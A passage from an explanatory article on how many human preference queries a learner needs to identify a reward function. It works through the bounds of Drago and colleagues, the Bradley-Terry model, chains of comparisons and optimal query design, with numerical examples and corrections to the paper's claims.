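An online learner needs fewer queries, but still more than the sorting bound. The two-stage problem is the same as a known problem in computer science, sorting all the sums of one number from a list A and one from a list B. Kane, Lovett and Moran (2017), in *Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems*, explain that Michael Fredman settled in 1976 how many comparisons this takes. If each list has n numbers, the total grows in proportion to n². Sorting the two lists separately takes only about n log n comparisons, so for large problems most of the queries are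 needed to find trade-offs between the stages.

The counting argument can't show this. The sums have far fewer possible orders than an arbitrary list of n² numbers would, because they all come from the same 2n numbers. If every answer halved the number of possible orders, about n log n queries would be enough. But the learner can't always find a comparison of two sums that comes close to halving it.

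Kane and colleagues show that a different kind of question removes most of this cost. The learner would show a person four breakfasts and ask whether the first is better than the second by more than the third is better than the fourth. If it can ask such questions as well as ordinary ones, the number for two stages falls to the order of n log² n. Their general theorem also covers longer tasks, and it implies that H stages take at most on the order of

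H² × SA × log(SA) × log(H × SA)

questions, which no longer grows exponentially with the horizon. However, the theorem assumes that people can judge accurately how much better one breakfast is than another, which is harder than saying which is better.

### What happens if one query is missing?

Drago and colleagues argue that when answers are noise-free, a learner can't skip some of these queries and settle for a small error in the reward. Their Theorem 4.3 states that removing any query from a minimal set makes the worst-case error as large as the largest possible reward, R_max.

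The error is again the Hausdorff distance between the compatible set and the learner's set. To calculate it, we first define the distance between two individual rewards as their largest difference in any entry. For each reward in one set, we find the distance to the nearest reward in the other set. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances, taken over both sets. In symbols, for sets R and R̂, it is

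max { sup over r in R of inf over r̂ in R̂ of ‖r − r̂‖, sup over r̂ in R̂ of inf over r in R of ‖r̂ − r‖ }.

Here ‖r − r̂‖ is the distance between two individual rewards, and sup and inf are the largest and smallest values, or the limits the values approach.

Leaving out a query never removes a compatible reward from the learner's set, so every compatible reward is at distance 0 from that set. Only the second half of the formula therefore matters. It is the largest distance from any reward the learner still considers possible to the nearest compatible one.

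Suppose R_max is 3, the true order is again W, X, Y, Z, and the learner has compared every neighbouring pair except X and Y. The answers show only that X is better than W and Z is better than Y. A reward of 0 for W and Y and 3 for X and Z fits these answers but wrongly puts X above Y.

| Reward | W | X | Y | Z | Distance from the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong reward that fits the answers | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
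| A compatible reward like the one in the proof | 0 | 0.01 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| A closer compatible reward | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.52 | 1.51 |

In their proof, Drago and colleagues choose a compatible reward that puts the two options at opposite ends of the range, and a wrong reward that reverses them. These rewards are almost R_max apart. But the Hausdorff distance depends on the nearest compatible reward, and the last row of the table shows one that is only about half as far from the wrong reward.

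In fact, the distance can never exceed R_max/2 if all rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Drago and colleagues themselves note that a compatible reward stays compatible if we multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. We can therefore take any compatible reward r and shrink it towards the middle of the range:

new reward = R_max/2 + α(r − R_max/2).

For any α between 0 and 1, the new reward ranks all trajectories as r does. As α approaches 0, all its entries approach R_max/2, and every entry of any reward in the range is within R_max/2 of that value. The theorem's value of R_max is therefore too high by a factor of two. In the example, the distance is exactly R_max/2, or 1.5, because no reward that ranks X below Y can be closer than that to one that assigns 3 to X and 0 to Y.

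The main conclusion still holds for a single stage after this correction. The worst-case error doesn't shrink until the learner has asked a sufficient set of queries. Suppose an offline learner with 25 options asks 299 of the 300 queries. If the missing query is between neighbours, the distance is R_max/2, the same as for a learner that has asked nothing. Otherwise, the learner can infer the missing answer and the distance is 0. Since 24 of the 300 queries are between neighbours, a query left out at random matters 8% of the time.

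With several stages, the error can lie between zero and the maximum. Drago and colleagues conclude that every insufficient query set has the maximum error for at least some problems. But consider two stages with two options each, R_max = 3, and a learner that knows the order within both stages but not the trade-off between them. The reward furthest from being compatible gives 3 and 0 at the stage that should matter less, and almost equal rewards, both close to 0, at the other. Changing the rewards to 2 and 1 at the stage that should matter less, and to 1 and 0 at the other, brings it to the edge of the compatible set. The distance is therefore 1, or R_max/3, and by symmetry it is the same whichever stage matters more.

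### How much return does a wrong order cost?

Drago and colleagues write in their abstract that using fewer queries "may lead to arbitrarily large suboptimality". With rewards between 0 and R_max, the error in the learned reward is at most R_max/2, so it can be arbitrarily large only if R_max can be. This reward error is also not the same as a loss of true return.

The distance is a poor measure of how well an individual reward ranks the options. A reward that assigns 1.52, 1.51, 1.49 and 1.48 to W, X, Y and Z puts all four options in the wrong order, but it is only 0.04 away from the compatible reward in the last row of the table. A robot that followed it would choose W, the worst option.

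The loss of true return depends instead on the gap in true reward between the options the learner confuses. Suppose the missing query is between Y and Z, the two best options. If their true rewards are 2.99 and 3, a learner that wrongly chooses Y loses only 0.01. The Hausdorff distance is still 1.5, because the learner can't rule out a reward of 3 for Y and almost 0 for Z.

Neighbours in the order aren't always close in value. If W, X and Y are worth 0, 0.01 and 0.02 and Z is worth 3, the same mistake loses 2.98 in value. The answers to the other five queries are the same in both cases, so the learner doesn't know whether the missing query is worth asking. Large gaps can't be common, though, because the gaps add up to at most R_max. With 25 options and an R_max of 3, the average gap is at most 0.125, and no more than two of the 24 gaps can be larger than 1.

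With several stages, ranking two nearly equal options wrongly can lose more reward than the gap between them. Suppose Z is better than Y by 0.01 at the first stage, but the learned reward puts Y ahead by 3. If choosing Y means giving up a reward of 1 at the second stage, the robot will still choose Y and lose 1.01 in total. To prevent this, the learner has to compare whole trajectories that involve the trade-off, even if the order of Y and Z doesn't matter on its own.

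## How many queries are needed when answers are noisy?

When answers are noise-free, the learner uses most of its queries to find the trade-offs between stages. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it can skip those queries because it can infer both the size and the direction of a gap from the probability of an answer. If quick cooking beats careful cooking by 1 and careful serving beats rushed serving by 1, the learner knows that the two advantages cancel out without asking anyone to compare them.

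The price is repetition, because the learner can only estimate a probability from many answers to the same query.

### If people could report probabilities

Drago and colleagues begin with an idealised case in which the person answers a query with the exact probability of preferring the first trajectory. They don't consider this realistic, but it shows how many different queries the learner needs, before counting any repeats.

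The inverse of the sigmoid, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns each reported probability into a linear equation in the unknown rewards. The learner has H(SA − 1) gaps to find, and one equation can remove only one unknown, so it needs at least

H(SA − 1)

queries, which is Theorem 5.1. The same number is also enough. The egg problem takes 10 queries, compared with at least 480 for an offline learner with noise-free answers. With 25 state-action pairs and five stages, it takes 120 instead of about 39 trillion.

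One way to choose the queries is to use a query chain at each stage. The learner puts the state-action pairs in a line and compares each with the next, using two trajectories that are the same at every other stage. For the four options in the order Z, Y, X, W, each query has a probability of 0.731. If we write each option's letter for its reward, the equations are

Z − Y = ln(0.731/0.269) = 1

Y − X = 1

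X − W = 1

W = 0.

The last line fixes the constant to pick one of the infinitely many compatible rewards, and doesn't come from anyone's answer. Solving upwards from that line gives X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 3.

With exact probabilities, the order of the chain doesn't matter, and any other three queries that link the four options would work too. (The paper's own example of a minimum set that isn't a chain does link its four options in a line. It fails the formal definition only because one query lists its two trajectories in the opposite order.)

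### From single answers to a gap

In the realistic case, the learner asks each query m times, calculates the fraction of answers that favour the first trajectory, and converts that fraction into a gap as before. The conversion multiplies a small error in p by about 1/(p(1 − p)), a factor whose largest possible value is κ.

The last column of the table gives the number of answers needed to reduce the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its random error) to 0.1.

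| True gap | p | p(1 − p) | Error in the gap if the estimate of p is 0.01 too low | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.05 | 509 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.20 | 2,214 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.92 | 15,042 |

With only ten answers about a gap of 5, all ten will usually be the same. The observed fraction is then 1, and the formula gives an infinite gap.

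The same problem affects policy optimisation. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the large number of queries needed by earlier methods for training chatbots to this division by the slope of the sigmoid.

Drago and colleagues summarise the quality of a query set by its index, V, which is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its queries. The index depends only on the most lopsided query and can't exceed 1/4. For the four options, it varies with the order of the chain:

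| Chain | Sizes of the gaps | Index |
|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 1, 1, 1 | 0.197 |
| W, Y, X, Z | 2, 1, 2 | 0.105 |
| X, W, Z, Y | 1, 3, 1 | 0.045 |

The chain that follows the true order always has the highest possible index, V\*. Its most lopsided query compares the two neighbours with the largest gap between them. Any set of queries that links all the options must include a comparison between an option above this gap and one below it, and those two are at least as far apart as the neighbours. Every linking set therefore includes a query at least as lopsided as the chain's worst.

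### How errors add up along a chain

A chain includes no direct comparison of its two ends. The learner finds the difference between W and Z by adding three estimated gaps, so their errors add up too.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the comparisons as an electrical network. Each compared pair is a wire whose conductance is the number of answers times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one option is preferred to the other, so a pair with few or very lopsided answers has a high resistance. If the comparisons connect the options well enough, the variance of the estimated difference between two options is approximately their effective resistance, which is the resistance of the whole network measured from one to the other.

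The resistances of the links in a chain add, like those of wires in series. With 1,000 answers per query, each link of the chain W, X, Y, Z has a resistance of 1/(1,000 × 0.197) = 0.0051, and the standard error of its gap is the square root of that, 0.071. The resistance between W and Z is three times as high, so the standard error of their gap is 0.124. In a chain of 25 options, the two ends are 24 links apart, so the standard error of the gap between them is √24 ≈ 4.9 times that of a single link.

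Lemma 5.2 of Drago and colleagues turns this accumulation into a number of queries. It considers a fixed chain whose index the learner already knows, and asks how many answers are enough for the learned reward to be within ε of a compatible one with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Solving the equations turns errors in the gaps into errors in the rewards. If we measure each set of errors by the square root of its sum of squares, this step can magnify the total by a factor proportional to SA.
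2. There are SA − 1 gaps at each stage, so their total error can be √(SA − 1) times the largest single one. Each gap therefore has to be accurate to about ε/(SA)^(3/2).
3. To find a gap this accurately, the learner has to know p to within about V × ε/(SA)^(3/2). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability, gives the number of answers per query as roughly (SA)³ ln(1/δ)/(ε²V²).
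4. Each stage has SA − 1 queries, and there are H stages.

Multiplying these together and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors gives an upper bound of the order of

S⁴A⁴H ln(1/δ)/(ε²V²).

The full bound has one more factor, e raised to the power ε/(SA)^(3/2). Drago and colleagues drop it when R_max, the largest possible reward, is at most of the order of SA. (The appendix gives a looser condition, with S²A² instead of SA, but its derivation leads to SA.) This factor hardly matters in practice. With nine state-action pairs and an ε of 0.1, it is 1.004. A wide range of rewards increases the bound far more through V, because it allows larger gaps between neighbours.

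### Searching for a good chain

The order of the chain has a large effect on this bound. Using the chain X, W, Z, Y instead of W, X, Y, Z divides the index by 4.4 and so multiplies the bound by about 19. But the best chain follows the true order of the rewards, which the learner doesn't know at the start.

Drago and colleagues propose an algorithm called λ-SQE (successive query elimination) to find a good chain. It treats each stage separately and starts with all SA(SA − 1)/2 queries that isolate two state-action pairs. It then works in rounds:

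1. Ask every remaining query once, and update the estimate of its probability p.
2. Put a confidence interval around each estimate. After t rounds, the interval extends β(t) = √(ln(4SA(SA − 1)t²/δ)/(2t)) on either side. The largest and smallest values of p(1 − p) inside it are the query's optimistic and pessimistic scores.
3. Find the linking set with the best pessimistic index, using the pessimistic scores.
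4. For each query outside this set, find the best linking set that includes it, using the optimistic scores. If even this optimistic index is lower than the pessimistic index from step 3, discard the query.
5. Stop if only SA − 1 queries remain, or if the best optimistic index is at most 1 + λ times the best pessimistic one.

Steps 3 and 4 use a procedure called BestBasis. It treats the options as points and the queries as lines between them, then goes through the queries from the lowest score to the highest and removes each one unless this would split the points into separate groups. The remaining queries form a spanning tree, which connects all the points without loops. With the true scores for our four options, BestBasis first removes the query between Z and W, then the two queries with gaps of 2. It keeps the other three because removing any of them would split the points, and these form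 the chain W, X, Y, Z.

With estimated scores, the tree may have branches, though Drago and colleagues still call it a chain. A branched tree also links any two options in at most SA − 1 steps, so errors propagate no further than they would in a chain.

Suppose δ is 0.05 and the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities throughout. With λ set to 0, the algorithm discards the query between Z and W after 828 rounds and the two queries with gaps of 2 after about 1,970. Only the best chain is then left, and the algorithm has used roughly 10,700 answers. With λ set to 1, it stops after 583 rounds and 3,498 answers. It outputs the best chain even though it hasn't discarded anything.

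#### What the tolerance λ means

The parameter λ says how much worse than the best chain the result may be. Drago and colleagues define a chain as λ-optimal if its index V satisfies V ≤ (1 + λ)V\*. As printed, this condition excludes nothing, because V\* is the highest possible index and every chain satisfies it. The definition that fits the algorithm is

V\* ≤ (1 + λ)V,

and it follows from the stopping rule. As long as the confidence intervals contain the true probabilities, V\* is at most the best optimistic index. When the algorithm stops, that is at most 1 + λ times the best pessimistic index, which is in turn no higher than the true index of the set it returns. For the four options, a λ of 0.5 guarantees an index of at least 0.131, and only the best chain achieves this. A λ of 1 guarantees 0.098, so the chain W, Y, X, Z would also be acceptable.

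Discarding a query takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/Δ² rounds, where Δ, the query's suboptimality gap, is V\* minus the best index of any linking set that contains the query. This can be very slow when the query is almost as good as the best ones. Suppose three options are worth 0, 0.01 and 1.01. Comparing the third with the first is nearly as informative as comparing it with the second, so Δ is only about 0.0009, compared with 0.092 for the queries with gaps of 2 in our usual example. The algorithm would therefore need about 10,000 times as many rounds, even though the choice between the two comparisons hardly matters.

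Setting λ to 0 can even prevent the algorithm from finishing. Suppose the options are worth 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3. The gap of 2.8 determines the index of every good linking set, so the learner can compare 0 with 0.2 instead of 0 with 0.1 without changing the index. Δ is therefore zero for that query, the algorithm never discards it, and the optimistic and pessimistic indices never become equal. Theorem 5.4, which bounds the number of queries for λ = 0, divides by the Δ of every query outside the best chain, so it gives no finite bound in this case.

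A positive λ solves both problems. Theorem 5.5 limits the number of times the algorithm asks any one query to the order of

the smaller of ln(1/δ)/Δ² and (2 + λ)² ln(1/δ)/(λ²V\*²).

The second expression doesn't contain Δ, so it stays finite however similar the queries are.

The rounds also make the work easy to share. For a problem with 25 state-action pairs and five stages, each early round has 1,500 queries, and a different person could answer each one. The learner has to wait only between rounds.

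### From a good chain to a reward

Once it has a good chain, the learner can measure the gaps along it. Drago and colleagues combine the two steps in an algorithm called SERE (successive elimination reward estimation):

1. Run λ-SQE at each stage to choose a set of SA − 1 queries.
2. Use the pessimistic scores from the search to decide how many answers each chosen query needs, and collect them.
3. Convert the observed frequencies into gaps with the inverse sigmoid, and solve the equations for the rewards.

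Unlike in Lemma 5.2, the learner doesn't need to know the index in advance, because the search provides a lower estimate of it. The search and the measurement can each fail with probability δ, so the final reward is within ε of a compatible one with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

Theorem C.1 bounds the total cost by a sum of two terms, again without constants and logarithmic factors. Measuring the gaps takes

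S⁴A⁴H ln(1/δ)/(ε²V\*²) × ((2 + λ)/(2 − 3λ/2))²

answers, and searching for the chain takes

S²A²H ln(1/δ)/V\*² × ((2 + λ)/λ)².

The number of queries needed for the search grows with the square of SA and doesn't depend on ε. To pick a chain, the learner only has to know roughly how strongly the answers to each query favor one option, whereas to measure the rewards it must estimate each answer probability to high accuracy.

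Drago and colleagues choose λ proportional to ε/(SA). This brings the last factor in the number of measuring queries close to 1 and raises the number of search queries to the same order as the number used for measuring. The total has the same order as the bound in Lemma 5.2 for a learner who is told the best chain and its index at the start. Not knowing how the rewards are ranked therefore doesn't change the order of the total.

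A fixed λ also achieves this. With λ at 0.5, the measuring bound is four times as large as with the best chain, but the search term is only 25 × S²A²H ln(1/δ)/V\*², which is negligible when ε is small. (Drago and colleagues allow values of λ up to 1.5, but the bound is infinite at 4/3, so it only makes sense below that.)

### How large is the bound?

A polynomial bound can still be very large. The table evaluates S⁴A⁴H ln(1/δ)/(ε²V²) for five stages, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. It sets the index V to its highest possible value, 1/4, so any real problem would give larger numbers. The last row is a rough estimate of how many queries the same kind of chain needs.

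| | 9 state-action pairs | 25 state-action pairs |
|---|---|---|
| (SA)⁴ | 6,561 | 390,625 |
| Leading term of the bound | 157 million | 9.4 billion |
| Rough estimate for the same chain | 1.2 million | 10 million |

Christiano and colleagues' raters typically took about four seconds per answer. At that pace, one person working without a break would need about 20 years to give 157 million answers, for a problem with only three states and three actions. The larger problem would take nearly 1,200 years. Including the constants and logarithms from the proof makes the guarantee for nine state-action pairs about ten times larger.

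These are upper bounds, so a learner may need fewer answers. Drago and colleagues prove no matching lower bound for noisy answers, and their proof uses conservative estimates. It bounds the sum of the squared errors, although the Hausdorff distance depends only on the largest error. It also allows for all the errors along a chain pointing in the worst direction, although independent errors partly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality makes the bound larger when queries are lopsided, because it doesn't account for how much less an observed frequency varies when p is near 0 or 1. This is why V is squared, whereas the number of answers in the earlier table grew only in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)).

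The rough estimate uses the resistances instead. At an index of 1/4, a link with m answers has a resistance of 4/m, so the eight links between nine options have a total resistance of 32/m. For three standard errors to fit within 0.1, m must be 28,800. Eight queries at each of five stages then take about 1.2 million answers. This is still a large number, but it is less than a hundredth of the leading term. For small ε, the estimate also grows with the square of SA instead of the fourth power.

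Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how the pattern of comparisons affects the smallest error that any method can guarantee. For d options and n answers spread evenly along a chain, they proved that this error, measured as a sum of squares, lies between the order of d³/n and d⁴/n. The upper bound corresponds to the fourth power in Lemma 5.2. The lower bound allows a third power, and they conjecture a formula that would give exactly a third power.

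They also found that chains are a poor pattern in general. If the learner compares one option with all the others, or every option with every other, the error is only of the order of d²/n, because any two options are then at most two links apart. The index V doesn't reflect this advantage, because it depends on the worst link, not on the number of links between two options. But these rates hold for a fixed range of rewards, so they leave out most of the error that lopsided queries add. Comparing W with each of the other options avoids long paths but includes the query between W and Z.

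### Is the weaker goal cheaper?

Drago and colleagues say that compatible reward identification tends to need more queries than policy optimisation, and the published bounds seem consistent with this. REGIME's bound is of order κ²d²/ε². When each state-action pair has its own reward, d equals SA, so REGIME's bound contains (SA)² where SERE's contains (SA)⁴.

This comparison is misleading, partly because ε is the largest error in any entry of the reward for SERE but the regret of the final policy for REGIME. A reward accurate to within ε guarantees a regret of at most 2Hε, so guaranteeing the same regret as REGIME multiplies SERE's bound by 4H² and raises the horizon term in that bound to H³.

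The short form of REGIME's bound also omits several factors. The full theorem of Zhan and colleagues contains H⁵ and B², where B limits the length of the reward weight vector at each stage. If there are SA separate rewards between 0 and 1, B² can be as large as SA. The bound then grows with the third power of SA, only one power lower than SERE's bound.

The largest difference can come from κ and V. Both describe how lopsided the answers are, but κ covers every possible difference in return between two whole trajectories, while V covers only the queries the learner asks. SERE's queries isolate a difference at one stage, and a good chain keeps those differences small. The next table compares the short forms, κ²(SA)² and (SA)⁴/V\*², for rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 at each stage. The largest possible return, r_max, is 1 if only one stage gives a reward and 5 if five stages do.

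| State-action pairs | SERE | REGIME, r_max = 1 | REGIME, r_max = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 106,000 | 2,100 | 1.8 million |
| 25 | 6.3 million | 16,000 | 14 million |

REGIME's bound is much lower when returns are small, but when rewards come at every stage, it is higher than the bound for the goal that supposedly needs more queries.

If both learners could show people the same trajectories, finding a good policy would never need more answers than identifying the reward, since an accurate enough reward always leads to a good policy. But SERE can show people any sequence, while REGIME has to produce its trajectories by acting in the environment. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes this requirement as one of the main extra difficulties of choosing queries in reinforcement learning. However, unlike SERE, REGIME can tolerate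 poor estimates of rewards that no policy collects often.

Neither count of answers includes the work of learning the dynamics. REGIME learns them itself, but a robot that uses SERE's reward still has to learn them before it can plan.

#### Policy learners that avoid κ²

REGIME's bound for policy optimisation can be improved. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that REGIME's search for the two most different policies is computationally intractable, even in problems with few states and actions. Their method draws a plausible reward at random, trains a policy on it by ordinary reinforcement learning, and compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. Its total regret over T comparisons grows in proportion to √(κd³T), ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average regret falls below ε after about κd³/ε² comparisons. This bound has one more factor of d than REGIME's,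 but it grows with κ instead of κ², which is about 22,600 when κ is about 150.

For chatbots that give one response to each prompt, Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, needs a number of answers that grows polynomially with the range of rewards, rather than exponentially. Earlier methods often compared the current policy's response with one from a fixed, weaker policy. As the chatbot improves, it wins nearly all of these comparisons, and the answers stop showing which of its responses are best. SE-POPO works in intervals, and at the end of each one it replaces the comparison policy with the policy it has just learned.

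*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives a similar result for single-stage problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options for comparison. In its bound on total regret, κ appears only in a term that makes up a shrinking share of the bound as the number of comparisons grows.

Reward identification can't always avoid lopsided queries in this way. Suppose a single-stage problem has only two options, whose rewards differ by 10. The person picks the worse one about once in 22,000 answers, and the learner can only measure the gap by counting these rare mistakes. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million answers. A policy learner only has to learn which option is better. Ten identical answers are good evidence of that, because they would occur less than once in 500 times if the two options were equally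 good.

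## Should people be asked to compare similar options?

To identify the whole reward with few answers, Drago and colleagues advise comparing trajectories whose returns are as similar as possible. This advice follows from their bounds for the Bradley-Terry model, although they had expected large differences in return to be more informative. Common sense also suggests asking easier questions, because someone who likes two breakfasts almost equally will choose between them almost at random.

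Useful queries compare different actions with similar returns, meaning the person values them almost equally. Comparing a breakfast with itself provides no information because the answer is always a tie.

### What one answer reveals

Suppose the learner wants to measure the gap in reward between two options. The slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), determines how much the preference probability p changes with the gap. A steeper slope makes the change easier to detect, but the answers are also noisy. If we count a choice of the first option as 1 and of the second as 0, the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p) too. The information in one answer, which statisticians call Fisher information, is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

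(p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p).

This is largest at p = 1/2. Answers are noisiest at a tie, but p also changes fastest with the gap there, and the formula squares this slope but not the noise. With n answers, the variance of the estimated gap is about 1/(n p(1 − p)).

Comparing similar options gives a more accurate estimate of the gap between them, but the learner may still be unable to tell which is better. With 100 answers, the standard error is 0.2 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.47 for a gap of 3. The error is twice the size of the smaller gap but less than a sixth of the larger one.

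### A chain or a direct comparison?

When people compare only similar options, errors add up along the chain of comparisons. Drago and colleagues don't work out whether a chain or a direct comparison estimates the gap between W and Z more accurately, but we can do so with the approximation above. The table also covers ten options spaced 0.1 apart.

| Variance of the estimated gap between the two ends | W to Z, three steps of 1 | Ten options, nine steps of 0.1 |
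|---|---|---|
| Chain, n answers to each query | 15.3/n | 36.1/n |
| Direct comparison, n answers | 22.1/n | 4.9/n |
| Chain, n answers in total | 45.8/n | 325/n |

With n answers to each query, the chain is more accurate for W and Z. For the ten options, the direct comparison is seven times as accurate with a ninth of the answers. Yet the index favours the chain in both cases, because it reflects only the most lopsided query. Drago and colleagues allow for accumulated errors only through factors of SA in their bound. These factors are the same for every chain, so their search for a good chain does not account for accumulated errors.

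A better estimator wouldn't solve the problem. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that once each compared pair has enough answers, the lowest achievable error grows with the square root of the comparison network's resistance, up to logarithmic factors.

In both cases, the direct comparison gives a better estimate of the gap between the ends than the chain does with the same total number of answers. But the learner must also estimate the other gaps, which the chain measures at the same time. D-optimality is a standard way to judge a whole set of queries. A design (a way of dividing the answers among the queries) is D-optimal if it minimizes the volume of the region of plausible rewards.

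Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, worked out when a chain meets this standard. For every pair of options, the variance along the chain must be no larger than that of a direct comparison, with n answers to each query. The first two rows of the table show this comparison. W and Z meet the condition, but options two steps apart narrowly fail it, because their variance is 10.2/n along the chain and 9.5/n directly.

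By our calculation, the D-optimal design for W, X, Y and Z allocates about 92% of the answers to neighbouring pairs and 8% to the pairs two steps apart. The plain chain is not optimal here, but it needs only about 0.3% more answers to do equally well. It would be optimal if the neighbours were at least 1.07 apart.

Kahle and colleagues also proved that when a design uses as few queries as possible, only a chain can be D-optimal. For four options, 12 of the 16 sufficient sets of three queries are chains, and each is optimal for some rewards. The other four, which compare one option with each of the rest, are never optimal.

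When the options are close in value, however, the learner should compare more pairs than those in a chain. Kahle and colleagues show that for four nearly equal options, the best design spreads the answers almost evenly over all six pairs. Spreading N answers evenly over all 45 pairs also works well for our ten options, giving every estimated gap a variance between about 37/N and 39/N. With the chain, the variance is 36/N for the gap between neighbours but 325/N for the gap between the two ends.

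### Making a lopsided query closer

Sometimes there is no option in between. In the egg problem, serving a cooked egg in a rush earns 3 and serving a burnt one earns 0, so a query that isolates this gap gives a variance of 22.1/n.

The learner can use the cooking stage to make the options closer in return. It could compare a carefully cooked egg served in a rush, which has a return of 3, to a quickly cooked egg that burnt, which has a return of 1. It can measure this difference of 2 with a variance of 9.5/n. To recover the serving gap, it adds the advantage of quick over careful cooking, which it has to measure anyway, with a variance of 5.1/n. The total variance is 14.6/n, about a third less than before.

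The search algorithm of Drago and colleagues doesn't consider this query, because it only uses queries that differ at one stage.

### When the reward depends on features

So far, every state-action pair has had its own unknown reward. Most practical reward models calculate rewards from features that the pairs share, which changes the best question to ask. Suppose the only unknown is how much a person dislikes waiting, and each minute actually lowers the reward by 0.1. The learner can ask the person to compare otherwise identical breakfasts that arrive any number of minutes apart. An answer about breakfasts x minutes apart gives x²p(1 − p) units of information about the penalty per minute.

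| Minutes apart | Gap in return | Chance of choosing the earlier breakfast | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.01 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 40,100 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.731 | 509 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 0.917 | 228 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.998 | 1,126 |

The best query compares options that are far from tied, with a gap of about 2.4 between them. Up to that point, a longer wait makes the answers more sensitive to the cost per minute, which outweighs the information lost as the answers become more one-sided. The learner doesn't know the cost in advance, so it has to start with a guess and adjust the wait as answers come in.

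Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the same principle to chatbots, where the features come from the last layer of the reward model. They recommend pairs of responses with very different features but only moderately different rewards. They compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models and two datasets. Methods based on D-optimality ranked responses more accurately and more consistently than the alternatives, which included choosing the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 1/2 and choosing those with the largest predicted differences in reward. The preferences in these tests came from existing reward models, not people, so the results don't show how well people answer such questions.

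### How much depends on the Bradley-Terry model?

Drago and colleagues suspect that their advice reflects a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. For any smooth answer function g, the information in one answer about a gap d is

g′(d)² / (g(d)(1 − g(d))),

where g′ is the slope of g. Close comparisons are therefore most informative when g is steepest near zero, as it is in the Bradley-Terry model and in the other common model, which assumes normally distributed noise.

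Occasional careless answers strengthen the case for close comparisons. The size of a large gap has to be estimated from people's rare mistakes, which are hard to tell apart from careless answers. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information from comparing two equal options falls only from 0.25 to 0.20, while the information from comparing options with a gap of 3 falls from 0.045 to 0.020.

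The advice fails if people can't notice small differences. Suppose a person chooses at random when the gap is below 0.15 and follows the Bradley-Terry model otherwise. This person would treat every neighbouring pair among the ten options as a tie. The chain would then put the two ends at the same value, although they differ by 0.9, and more answers wouldn't correct the error. Comparing the ends directly would avoid it.

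When answers are noise-free, the learner still has to compare options that are adjacent in the ranking to find their order, but it can't infer from the answers how much better one is than the other, even when they are nearly tied.

#### Measuring a trade-off without noise

Close decisions can reveal a trade-off even when the person makes no mistakes, if the learner sees many different cases. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study what an observer can learn from someone's yes-or-no decisions, such as a doctor's decision whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who doesn't need it and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. If the patient has a heart attack with probability q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) with treatment and (1 − c)q without it, so the doctor should treat the patient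 whenever q is at least c.

Suppose c is 0.2. If the doctor treats a patient with q = 0.25 but not one with q = 0.15, the observer knows that c lies between those values. Decisions about patients with q = 0.01 and q = 0.99 leave almost every value of c possible. If the right decision is always certain, the observer can never find c.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that finding the threshold c to within ε takes on the order of 1/(p_c ε) observed decisions, where p_c is the density of cases near c. If the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and finding c to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. Halving ε doubles this number, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model it would quadruple the number of answers needed.

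The doctor is uncertain about the patient but knows what matters, so these decisions aren't noisy in the Bradley-Terry sense. Still, the informative cases are again those where the two options have nearly equal value. A learner that could choose its cases would need even fewer, because it could halve the range for c with each question and narrow it to a width of 0.01 in seven questions. Laidlaw and Russell caution that people may judge a described choice differently from one they face in real life, which is one reason the two researchers study observed decisions.

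### When only the order matters

Wide gaps between options have an advantage if the learner only needs their order. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common way of producing comparisons for chatbots. The developer generates N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with a rejected response. The paper assumes the judge makes no mistakes.

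Two properties of the data determine how quickly the learner finds the order. The first is the margin, the gap between two responses under the reward the learner would find with unlimited data. With limited data, the learner reverses the order of two responses only if its estimation error exceeds their margin. The second is connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons cover the differences that matter in the final test. As N grows, the margins widen roughly in proportion to N, but most comparisons involve only the very best responses, so there are few among ordinary ones and connectivity can shrink exponentially.

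Their experiments partly support this. On artificial data, a large N gave better results when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, an N of 2 was up to 10% more accurate than an N of 8. On real prompts, where another reward model chose the best response, 2,048 comparisons with an N of 16 worked as well as 8,192 with an N of 2. In these tests, small values of N matched large ones when given more data, but never did better.

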